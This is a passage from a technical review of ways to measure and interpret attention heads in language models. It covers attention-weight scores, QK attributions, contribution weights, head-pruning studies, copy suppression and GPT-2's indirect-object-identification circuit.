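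Luger and colleagues describe a clearer case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, they found that the same head does two other things:

- It joins the parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
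- It joins the parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

A duplicate-token score would detect the attention between line breaks. A previous-token score would detect the other two behaviours but would not distinguish between them, because in both the head attends to the token just before the query.

Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three behaviours that look distinct might still be one computation. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its strongest outputs. They then projected these vectors onto the directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis). The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat this as a useful hint, not proof, because directions with a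 lot of variation need not affect the attention score. They leave a stronger test to future work, which would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head.

Even a correctly identified behaviour may have unexpected limits. Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly from the last three digits to the "1" only for the years 1000 to 1986. This cut-off was not visible in the attention patterns or the QK attributions for individual examples.

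*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined heads in the EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Some heads attended to several relations between tokens, or improved performance on several when the experimenters modified their attention. The method can only test relations that someone has already defined, so it may miss others.

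Heads that share high scores can also have different roles in a circuit. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name mover heads, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that all four rank in the top 10 per cent for both prefix matching and copying. Someone with only these scores would call all four induction heads. In the circuit, however, the induction heads act earlier, and their output reaches the name movers through other heads.

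*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the common practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after the task. The separate names make it hard to see how heads are related. A label that includes the test, such as "scores 0.7 for prefix matching on repeated random tokens", is clumsier but is limited to what the researcher measured.

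### When the head responds to something other than the attended token

In one passage, a middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" accounts for this. Luger and colleagues explained part of it by first working out what the head does with places.

The head attends mainly between names of places, people and teams. In sentences the researchers wrote, it seemed to pick out items that do not belong, such as Zambia in a list of European countries. The researchers generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

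The weights explain this preference. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the vectors into queries and keys, that similarity is −0.47, so the head gives low scores to a country paired with its own cities. For cities elsewhere, the similarity is about zero.

The passage with "Ivory" was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it. QK attributions showed that the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

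| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The presence of a Zambian feature at "a" was still unexplained. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. A search for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" found one in an earlier layer. It writes the same Zambian features to the position of "a", where the later head's keys pick them up.

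The substitutions strongly support the claim that the head responds to Zambia and not to the word "a". They support the "out of place" explanation less fully, because a median of 0.27 is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87. Something more specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original attention. Luger and colleagues also say they understand only part of this head, because many of its other examples don't clearly fit the pattern.

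A token-based score would have recorded attention from a place name to an article and classed it as noise. This kind of error is probably more common in later layers, where earlier heads have had more chances to move information between positions. If a head consistently attends to tokens that seem irrelevant, it makes sense to check what earlier heads have written at those positions before dismissing the pattern.

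### Cut-offs that a uniform head can pass

Token-based scores can mislabel even a head that spreads its attention evenly. In the sequence BOS A B C D A, such a head puts 0.167 of the final A's attention on each of the six visible keys. With a cut-off of 0.15, it would count as a sink head, a previous-token head, a duplicate-token head and an induction head at the same time.

Averaging over a short text doesn't solve this, because the early queries have even fewer keys. If we leave out the first query, a uniform head's average weight on the previous token in a text of n tokens is

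(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1).

This is 0.29 for 6 tokens and stays above 0.15 for texts of up to 17 tokens, which is longer than many test prompts. It is only 0.011 for 512 tokens.

Cut-offs are safer on longer random sequences. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and that some reach 0.98. On two copies of a 50-token sequence, a head that attends uniformly scores about 0.014, so a score of 0.3 would be about 20 times chance but would still leave 70 per cent of the head's attention unexplained.

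Token-based scores can vary with the type of input as well as its length. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) compared three types of input and found that prefix-matching heads were distributed similarly for each, but the strength of their scores varied. The same cut-off could therefore select more heads for one type of input than for another.

The uniform score is the minimum baseline to report. A stricter baseline keeps the length and the offset but removes the repetition. For two copies of N tokens, a researcher can replace the first copy with different random tokens and again measure the attention N − 1 positions back. If that attention remains high, the head attends to that distance whether or not the token repeats.

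Long lists of heads can overlap substantially by chance, so measures of overlap also need a baseline. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the top 3 per cent of heads on different datasets using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If two random lists each contain a fraction p of all heads, on average they share a fraction p² and together cover 2p − p². The expected coefficient is therefore about p / (2 − p), which is 0.015 for the top 3 per cent and 0.33 for the top half.

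### What QK attributions leave unexplained

QK attributions use more information than the tokens, but they explain a score and not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other keys. Suppose a head gives A a score of 8, B a score of 4 and five other keys a score of 0. B gets less than 2 per cent of the attention if A is present and about 92 per cent if it is absent, but the attribution for B is the same in both cases. A researcher can find the reason by inspecting the attributions for the other keys, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads follow this kind of rule, attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B.

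The published attributions also leave out position. If a text mentions several people with titles, a head that links names to titles presumably has to attend to the nearest title, and the attributions don't cover how it does so. In models with rotary position encoding, the formula must include the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

The result also depends on the features. If the autoencoder reconstructs a vector badly, the error terms can be large, and they have no interpretation. Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to trace how the model recognises a correct answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead identifies a few directions in a head's query space for each of two properties, an item's place in an order and its wording. It then splits the score into a part for each property and a remainder,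 which shows how much of the score the two properties fail to explain.

Splitting a score into terms is also of little use unless a few of them dominate. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studied a related way of splitting scores in a toy model and found that a score broke down into a few terms only when the two tokens contained at least one pair of the features of interest. If real heads behave similarly, a long list of small contributions may mean that the researcher chose a token pair the head doesn't specifically respond to.

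The hardest case in *HeadVis* is a head that Kamath and colleagues had found while studying multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and given three years to choose from, it attends to the right option through heads that respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Experiments that weakened this feature on the right option and strengthened it on a wrong one supported this account. The head they had found therefore became known as an answer selection head.

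On a broad sample of text, none of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. In the QK attributions for several examples, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the key contained something the model had marked as relevant, and the query indicated that the model was about to produce it. But the features were different each time. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment.

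For this head, principal component analysis showed a single cloud, whereas it had separated the three behaviours of the line-width head. The head's key weights also map many "relevant content" features to similar directions, even though those features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream. Both results are compatible with one general behaviour, which is Luger and colleagues' best guess, but they are not fully convinced. They have examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to check against the rest. Without one, nobody can write a content score for this head, because the score would need a rule for which keys to count.

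## What attention weights omit about a head's effect

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and 0.1 on another. If the first token's value vector is short enough, the second token contributes more to the output. Shape measures and content measures both use only the weights, so neither can detect this.

### Weighting attention by what the head moves

Let ṽ_j = W_O W_V x_j be the vector that a head would write if it attended only to token j. The head's output is o = Σ a_j ṽ_j, so token j adds a_j ṽ_j to it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a token's role by the length of this vector, ‖a_j ṽ_j‖, instead of by the attention weight a_j alone.

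A head might give one token an attention weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3, respectively, the tokens add vectors with lengths of 0.09 and 0.30, so the token with less attention contributes more than three times as much. These numbers are invented, but attention sinks in real models often have value vectors close to zero.

Length still leaves out direction, because two long vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define a token's contribution weight as

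c_j = ⟨o, a_j ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o‖² = a_j · (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, ṽ_j),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The contribution weights of a row sum to 1, because the vectors a_j ṽ_j sum to o. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which means that the token pushes against the head's overall output. In the example, they depend on the angle between the two value vectors:

| Directions of the two value vectors | Length of output | Contribution weight, token with 0.9 attention | Contribution weight, token with 0.1 attention |
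|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Perpendicular | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Opposite | 0.21 | −0.43 | 1.43 |

A second version of the measure replaces o with the combined output of all heads in the layer. The weights then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so they also reflect how much each head contributes to that output.

To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each head by their average score over later queries. They then set the value vectors of the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer and recorded the change in perplexity. With a good measure, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom ones should raise it very little. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems and educational web text. Contribution weights generally did best, followed by norm-weighted attention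 and then plain attention. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length did.

The main experiment protected sink tokens from removal. When the researchers lifted this protection, plain attention ranked the sinks at the top, and removing them ruined the model immediately. By the test's own criterion, that would count in favour of plain attention. Excluding sinks makes sense if the aim is to find the tokens whose meaning matters, but the result is then little evidence of which tokens the model needs to work at all.

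Contribution weights also change the entropy. Because some are negative, Cunningham and Muça Cirone take their absolute values and rescale them to sum to 1 before computing it. These are their averages for Llama 8B, in nats:

| Measure | Without the first token | With the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 2.61 | 1.21 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 2.58 | 2.30 |
| Contribution weights | 2.27 | 1.79 |

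Without the first token, the heads are more selective than their attention suggests. Their average entropy is equivalent to an even split over about 10 tokens by contribution, compared with 14 by attention. With the first token, the comparison reverses, because that token's average contribution weight is only 0.142, a fifth of its average attention weight. (The paper prints the same first-token averages for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake. The discussion repeats the figures for the 8B model.)

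For tokens other than the first, attention weight moderately predicts contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in these tokens' contribution weights, and the product of attention weight and alignment explained 83 per cent. For the first token, attention weight alone explained 8 per cent.

### Whether a sink's small vector matters

Two papers disagree on whether attention to a sink has any effect, given that the sink's value vector is near zero. Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduces performance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that perplexity rose steadily as they shrank the vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The findings may be compatible, since a model can get worse at predicting text without losing much accuracy on benchmarks.

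Cunningham and Muça Cirone think the sink cancels noise. The value vectors of other tokens have an average cosine similarity of about +0.2 with one another, so many tiny attention weights on those tokens would add up to a drift in their shared direction. The sink's value vector would offset this drift because its average cosine similarity with the others is about −0.2.

A head's output is therefore not necessarily shortest when all its attention is on the sink. In the example with opposite vectors, if s is the weight on the token with the short vector, the output has length |3(1 − s) − 0.1s|. This is 0.21 at s = 0.9, falls to zero at s ≈ 0.97, and rises to 0.1 at s = 1. Exactly opposite vectors exaggerate the effect, but in a head of Llama-3.1-8B the output was also shortest at a sink weight well below 1. So ranking heads by sink weight is not quite the same as ranking them by how short their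 outputs are.

### Which heads can a model do without?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared several ways of finding heads that do nothing on a given input. They started with six scores:

| Score | What it uses | A head may be inactive if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | attention | high |
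| Average entropy of the rows | attention | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | values | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | values | low |
| Length of the output at the last token | output | low |
| Average length of the output | output | low |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more scores, making 12 in total. This matters because typical vector lengths vary greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may come from the head with the longest value vectors in the first layer or the head with the shortest in the last layer.

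High entropy does not necessarily mean that a head is inactive, because heads in early layers often attend broadly and those layers tend to be important. For example, the six broad heads in GPT-2 small's first layer summarise the text for the MLP.

The test used 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It worked as follows:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.
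2. Compute one of the scores for every head on that input.
3. Set the output of every head beyond a chosen threshold to zero, and let the model answer.
4. Repeat this for all the questions and compare the accuracy with that of the unmodified model.
5. Vary the threshold to find the largest share of heads that can go while accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original.

On average, the best score for each model, leaving out plain first-token weight, allowed 12.2 per cent of the heads to go. First-token weight allowed 4.6 per cent. The gap varied a great deal between models:

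| Model | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |

A head's average output length, divided by the layer average, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Entropy was never the best score, which is unsurprising because it does not distinguish sink heads from selective ones.

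The procedure chooses which heads to remove separately for each question, so a head removed on one question may be essential on the next. The 12 per cent average therefore doesn't mean that an eighth of a model's heads are useless. The average is also slightly inflated, because it uses whichever score did best for each model on the same questions. On two other multiple-choice tests, the corresponding averages were 21 and 14 per cent, so the share also depends on the task.

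The scores also selected different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to select about 10 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient. The highest value was 0.58, between output length at the last token and average output length, which means that these two scores shared almost three-quarters of their selected heads. Random sets of the same size would have a coefficient of about 0.05.

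First-token weight selected mostly different heads from every other score except its own normalised version. Each of the other scores selected fewer than 19 per cent of the heads that first-token weight selected, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Low entropy was one of these scores, so even two measures of the same attention rows can give mostly different sets of heads that look idle.

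Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that attention weights are a misleading signal of inactivity. Their results support this, but the rule fails partly for the simpler reason that it treats the first token as the sink. They observed that OLMo-2-7B divides its sink attention between two tokens and that Qwen2.5-7B mostly uses the second token. First-token weight did very badly in both models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which uses the first token, it beat all the other scores. Adding up the weight on every sink would probably have worked better, but Llama-3.1-8B also uses the first token, and output length still found twice as many heads there as first-token weight did.

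The test also favours heads with long outputs to some extent, because replacing a short vector with zeros is a small change. A head that writes the same long vector on every input carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could do a lot of harm. Mean ablation would rate such a head as dispensable, but a score based on output length would not.

Output length has the practical advantage that its thresholds carry over between datasets. Selecting 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a cut-off for first-token weight of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on a test of physical common sense, whereas the cut-offs for normalised output length were 0.457 and 0.435. Measuring output length doesn't save any computation, however, because the model has to compute a head's output first.

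### Removing heads by first-token weight

Weight on the first token (BOS) looks like a better guide to a head's effect in Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured the change in MMLU accuracy. In all three models, removing a head with a high average BOS weight had almost no effect, while removing one with a low BOS weight had more varied effects, including some clear drops in accuracy.

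That one head is dispensable doesn't show that many are dispensable together. Sok and colleagues therefore also removed a fixed share of the heads permanently, starting with those that had the highest BOS weight and sparing the first and last layers. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, before and after, on average over eight multiple-choice tests and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model has to write out a solution:

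| Model | Multiple choice (share of heads removed) | GSM8K (12.5% removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 (12.5%) | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 (12.5%) | 86.1 → 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6 → 69.4 (25%) | 71.5 → 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 63.1 (25%) | 49.1 → 44.5 |

When heads were removed according to their BOS weight, Qwen3-4B lost less than one point on multiple choice but more than half of its accuracy on maths problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the multiple-choice average fell modestly, but the MMLU score within it fell from 65 to 52 per cent, and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Two established pruning methods did even worse on GSM8K in all four models, so BOS weight is a comparatively good guide to which heads to remove. Even so, the losses are too large to conclude that these heads do nothing. Fu and colleagues cite both removal studies as evidence that models keep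 their accuracy after losing more than 25 per cent of their heads, but neither study's MMLU results support that claim.

A plausible reason for the maths result is that Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU questions. Heads that are dormant during a multiple-choice question may be active during a written calculation, just as the Llama 2 head that Guo and colleagues found is dormant on Wikipedia but active on computer code. Errors also accumulate in a written solution, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, while a multiple-choice answer requires only one prediction.

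### Same target, opposite effect

The length of a head's output measures how much the head writes, but not whether that output makes a given word more or less likely. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, its name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise that name's logit. Other heads attend to "Mary" from the same position and lower its logit.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the general behaviour behind this. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is already predicting and weakens that prediction. In the example, earlier heads have written a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position. The head's query encodes this prediction, so the head attends to "Mary" in the text, and its OV circuit then writes a vector that makes "Mary" a less likely output.

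The direct logit effect separates the two kinds of head. It measures what a head's output does to the logits if no later component reacts to it:

1. The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the token and position embeddings and the outputs of all heads and MLPs.
2. To get the logit of token t, the model normalises this vector, which includes dividing it by a number σ, and takes the dot product with a learned vector w_t.
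3. If we hold σ at its value from the actual run, the logit splits into one term per component, apart from a constant. A head with output o contributes D_t = w_t·o / σ, where w_t absorbs the remaining, linear parts of the normalisation.
4. Since o = Σ a_j ṽ_j, the head's term splits further into one part per attended token, a_j (w_t·ṽ_j) / σ.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually compare two candidate answers. The head's direct effect on "Mary" relative to "John" is (w_Mary − w_John)·o / σ.

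To see why the other measures fail here, take any head and reverse the sign of all its vectors ṽ_j. Its attention weights don't change. Its output becomes −o, which has the same length. Its contribution weights within the head don't change either, because both vectors in the dot product ⟨o, a_j ṽ_j⟩ reverse. Only the direct logit effect changes sign. With invented numbers, the two heads might look like this:

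| Measure | Name mover head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on "Mary" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Length of output | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution weight of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Direct effect on "Mary" relative to "John" | **+1.5** | **−1.5** |

The name mover multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the copy-suppression head divides them by the same factor. A researcher who saw only the first four rows would have no reason to suspect that the two heads differ. Real heads do not have exactly opposite effects like these.

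The version of contribution weights that compares each head with its whole layer doesn't solve the problem, because a negative value means that the head opposes the layer's combined output, which may itself be lowering the probability of "Mary". The copying score, computed from the OV circuit, comes closer, since a negative value suggests that a head tends to suppress the tokens it attends to. But it averages over the whole vocabulary, whereas the direct logit effect applies to one prediction in one sentence.

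### When a small write matters

The direct logit effect excludes how later components respond to what the head writes, and they often do respond. For example, removing a name mover weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the copy-suppression head has less to suppress and lowers the logit less than before. The model's output then changes by less than the name mover's direct effect. Other heads commonly make up for part of a missing head's effect, which researchers call backup behaviour. Cody Rushing, one of McDougall's co-authors, independently identified copy suppression while investigating this behaviour.

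Output length has a related weakness, because the importance of a write depends on which components read it. Suppose that a head adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at one position. If we ignore normalisation, a later head's attention score for that position changes by

Δs = (W_K^T q)·δ / √d_k,

where q is the later head's query. If δ has length 1, W_K^T q has length 30.5 and points the same way, and keys have 64 entries, the score rises by 3.8. With six visible keys that previously had equal scores, this raises the later head's weight on the position from 0.17 to 0.90. A δ of the same length that is perpendicular to W_K^T q would not change the score at all. If the average head in the layer writes a vector of length 10, a threshold on output length would treat both writes as negligible.

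This calculation shows that a small write can matter, but not how often it does. In the removal tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, many heads with small outputs could be removed with little loss. But a similar problem occurred with single tokens in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, most of their measures ranked some sinks among the least important tokens, and the model deteriorated as soon as those sinks were removed.

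A head with a long output vector can also be unimportant. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the outputs of two heads in the same layer can cancel before they reach the residual stream. A head can also write in a direction that no later component reads.

A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect on the logits because its output doesn't favour any particular next word. But removing it can still stop the model from continuing a repeated sequence if an induction head in a later layer depends on it to find the right token.

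## Whether the measures find the heads a circuit depends on

GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John is a useful test for measures of attention because causal experiments determined which heads are in it. A researcher can compute a measure for all 144 heads and check whether it identifies the heads on the published list. So far, these checks have shown that the change in a head's concentration between two kinds of prompt helps somewhat in predicting whether the head matters, though perhaps not much more than the head's depth in the model does.

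### Patching found the heads and attention named them

The task is indirect-object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues judged heads by how much intervening on them changed this logit difference.

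Their main tool was path patching, which tests the connection between a head and a later component:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the three-name version.
3. Record the input that the later component would receive in this run.
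4. Run the original sentence once more, give the later component the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the later component was using information about the names from the head under test. The effect cannot have passed through any of the other heads, because step 2 holds them fixed.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found five heads with a large direct effect on the logits. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, and patching the other two raised it. The first three attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and their OV circuits ranked the input name among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three the name mover heads. The other two, the negative name movers, are the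 copy-suppression heads discussed above.

Wang and colleagues next searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they named the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John).

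Patching also identified four heads earlier in the circuit that influence what the S-inhibition heads pass on. These four were labeled by their attention patterns. Two attended from the second "John" to the first (duplicate-token heads), and two attended from the second "John" to the token after the first (induction heads).

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | first "John" |
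| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | token after first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | varies |

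Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident when they ablated all three name movers to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated for the loss. The researchers kept the eight strongest of these heads that were in no other class, and describe that choice as arbitrary. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

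None of this used entropy or any other shape measure. Content measures did help, but mostly to describe heads that patching had already found. They would have had mixed success at finding those heads. Scores on random tokens would pick out 2.2 and 4.11, the strongest previous-token heads, as well as 5.5 and 6.9, which have two of the five highest induction scores. But the circuit contains only four induction heads, so at least six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores are not among them. A score can also miss heads that patching finds. Apart from its weight on the start token, head 5.8's largest attention weight is on the token after the first "John", and it is less than 0.1. Almost any cut-off would exclude this head, but patching its connection to the S-inhibition heads' keys reduced the logit difference.

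A head's attention to the right token also doesn't show what information the head passes on. The S-inhibition heads all attend to the second "John", and their output contains both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, as separate pieces of information. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that changed one or the other. The position had more than twice the name's effect on the logit difference (coefficients of about 2.3 and 1.0).

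### A test of concentration on the same circuit

Fields (2026), in *Attention Diagnostics*, a post on his website, tested whether shape measures change when the circuit is active. He wrote 50 prompts like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" and 50 in which no name repeats, such as "After Mary and John sat down for dinner, Sarah gave a gift to". Each prompt was 15 tokens long. For all 144 heads, he computed the KL divergence from uniform attention and the temperature susceptibility, which he divided by (log n)². For each measure, he then subtracted each head's average on the second set from its average on the first.

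The name movers, backup name movers, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads shifted clearly. Head 9.9, a name mover, attended more selectively when a name repeated. The induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads did not shift. Across the whole model, circuit heads tended to shift more than other heads. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave p = 0.0002 for KL and p < 0.0001 for susceptibility.

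The change in a measure between two sets of prompts is more informative than its value on one set because subtracting cancels whatever the head does on every prompt. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on BOS has a high KL divergence on both sets, and the difference is zero. If the prompts have equal length, the maximum entropy cancels too.

A rough calculation shows why a name mover's KL divergence would shift. Suppose the head puts 0.59 of its attention on "Mary" and spreads the rest evenly over the other 14 tokens. Its KL divergence is then 0.95 nats. If no name repeats, Mary and John are equally plausible recipients, and a head that split the same 0.59 evenly between them would have a KL divergence of 0.57 nats.

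For the same reason, the test misses any head that works the same way on every text. A previous-token head attends to the preceding token whether or not a name repeats, so its concentration should not change, even though the circuit depends on it. Fields gives this explanation for all three classes that did not shift. It fits previous-token heads well but the other two classes less well, because a duplicate-token head has no earlier copy to attend to in the second set of prompts and has to attend to something else.

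A head's concentrated attention may go to a sink such as BOS. If a duplicate-token head puts 0.9 on the first "John" when there is one and 0.9 on BOS when there isn't, its KL divergence is identical in both cases. The duplicate-token score at the second "John" would show the change. Fields acknowledges this limitation of KL divergence in working notes visible in the post's source code.

Another possibility is that Fields measured these heads at the wrong position. They act at the second "John", four tokens before the last one, while the classes that shifted all act at the last token. The post doesn't specify which query positions he used. If he used only the last one, he would have missed any change at the second "John", and if he averaged over all 15, the average would have heavily diluted it. Measuring each position separately would show whether this is the explanation.

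### How many heads would the test have found?

A p-value of 0.0002 makes it unlikely that the difference between the groups is chance, but it doesn't measure how many circuit heads someone could find this way in a model whose circuit is unknown. Fields reports no such detection rate. We can roughly estimate one because the Mann–Whitney statistic is a rescaled AUROC. With the 23 circuit heads Fields counts and 121 others, p = 0.0002 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which means that a randomly chosen circuit head has a larger KL shift than a randomly chosen other head about three times in four. For susceptibility, the AUROC is about 0.75 or higher.

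An AUROC of 0.74 is a modest result when most heads are outside the circuit. If the shifts for circuit heads and other heads followed bell curves of equal width, the 23 heads with the largest shifts would include about 9 of the 23 circuit heads, compared with about 4 if 23 heads were chosen at random.

Fields counts 23 heads in the circuit, but the published circuit has 26. (The abstract on the conference website gives 28, so the number has varied between versions.) Wang and colleagues call three of their heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear. Fields probably left these three out, though he doesn't mention it. If so, the test omitted three of the circuit heads that are hardest to recognise from their attention.

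Depth is a more serious problem. Fields expects attention to become more selective in later layers whether or not a head belongs to the circuit, and he reports a correlation of about 0.38 between layer and KL in his notes. Subtracting the scores on one set of prompts from those on the other removes any constant difference between layers. But attention in later layers may also change more in response to any change in the text, because earlier layers have done more to process it.

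Without the three fuzzy heads, the circuit has 23 heads, and 17 of them are in the last five layers. These 17 heads make up exactly the classes that shifted. Ranking all 144 heads by layer number alone gives an AUROC of 0.73, almost the same as ranking them by KL shift. The shift may still contain information that depth doesn't, which could be tested by comparing circuit heads with other heads in the same layer.

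The eight backup name movers count as successes for the test, but in the intact model they contribute little to the answer and take over only when the name movers are removed. Four of them already attend in a similar way to name movers. A shift in concentration can therefore identify a head that is able to take over from other heads, which may be useful to know, even though the model's answer currently depends little on that head.

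Susceptibility separated the groups at least as well as KL did, which Fields had not predicted. In an earlier post, he had predicted that an active circuit head would have high KL and low susceptibility (certain and stable), and that an inactive one would have low values of both, so susceptibility should hardly change between the two sets of prompts. Fields calls the result surprising and says he needs to think more about what the measure captures. According to his notes, the shifts in KL and susceptibility have a correlation of 0.70 across heads, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

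Some heads outside the circuit, including 9.4 and 10.3, also shifted a lot. Fields thinks they respond to grammatical features of the prompts. Each prompt in the second set also names three different people, rather than the two in the first set, so a head that responds only to the number of people would shift too.

Fields also looked for heads whose KL rises and falls together across prompts. The change in correlation between head 8.1 and one of the name movers from one prompt set to the other was five standard deviations from zero. Fields suggests, half-jokingly, that 8.1 could be a circuit head that the original study missed. He points out that two heads can be correlated because a third drives both, and he did not ablate 8.1 to check. The method is reasonable for finding candidates like this, provided that someone runs the causal test afterwards.

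### Two equally concentrated heads in a tabular model

How concentrated a head's attention is, as opposed to how much that concentration changes, was a poor guide to the head's causal importance in at least one direct comparison. Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables. It has 18 layers, each with three heads in the part they examined, which moves information between columns. They generated one dataset whose target was a·b + c and another whose target was the square of the sum of 50 variables.

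In the first layer, layer 0, heads 0 and 2 had almost the same normalised entropy:

| Head in layer 0 | Entropy, first dataset | Entropy, second dataset | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | close to zero |
| Head 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.076 and 0.066 standard deviations |

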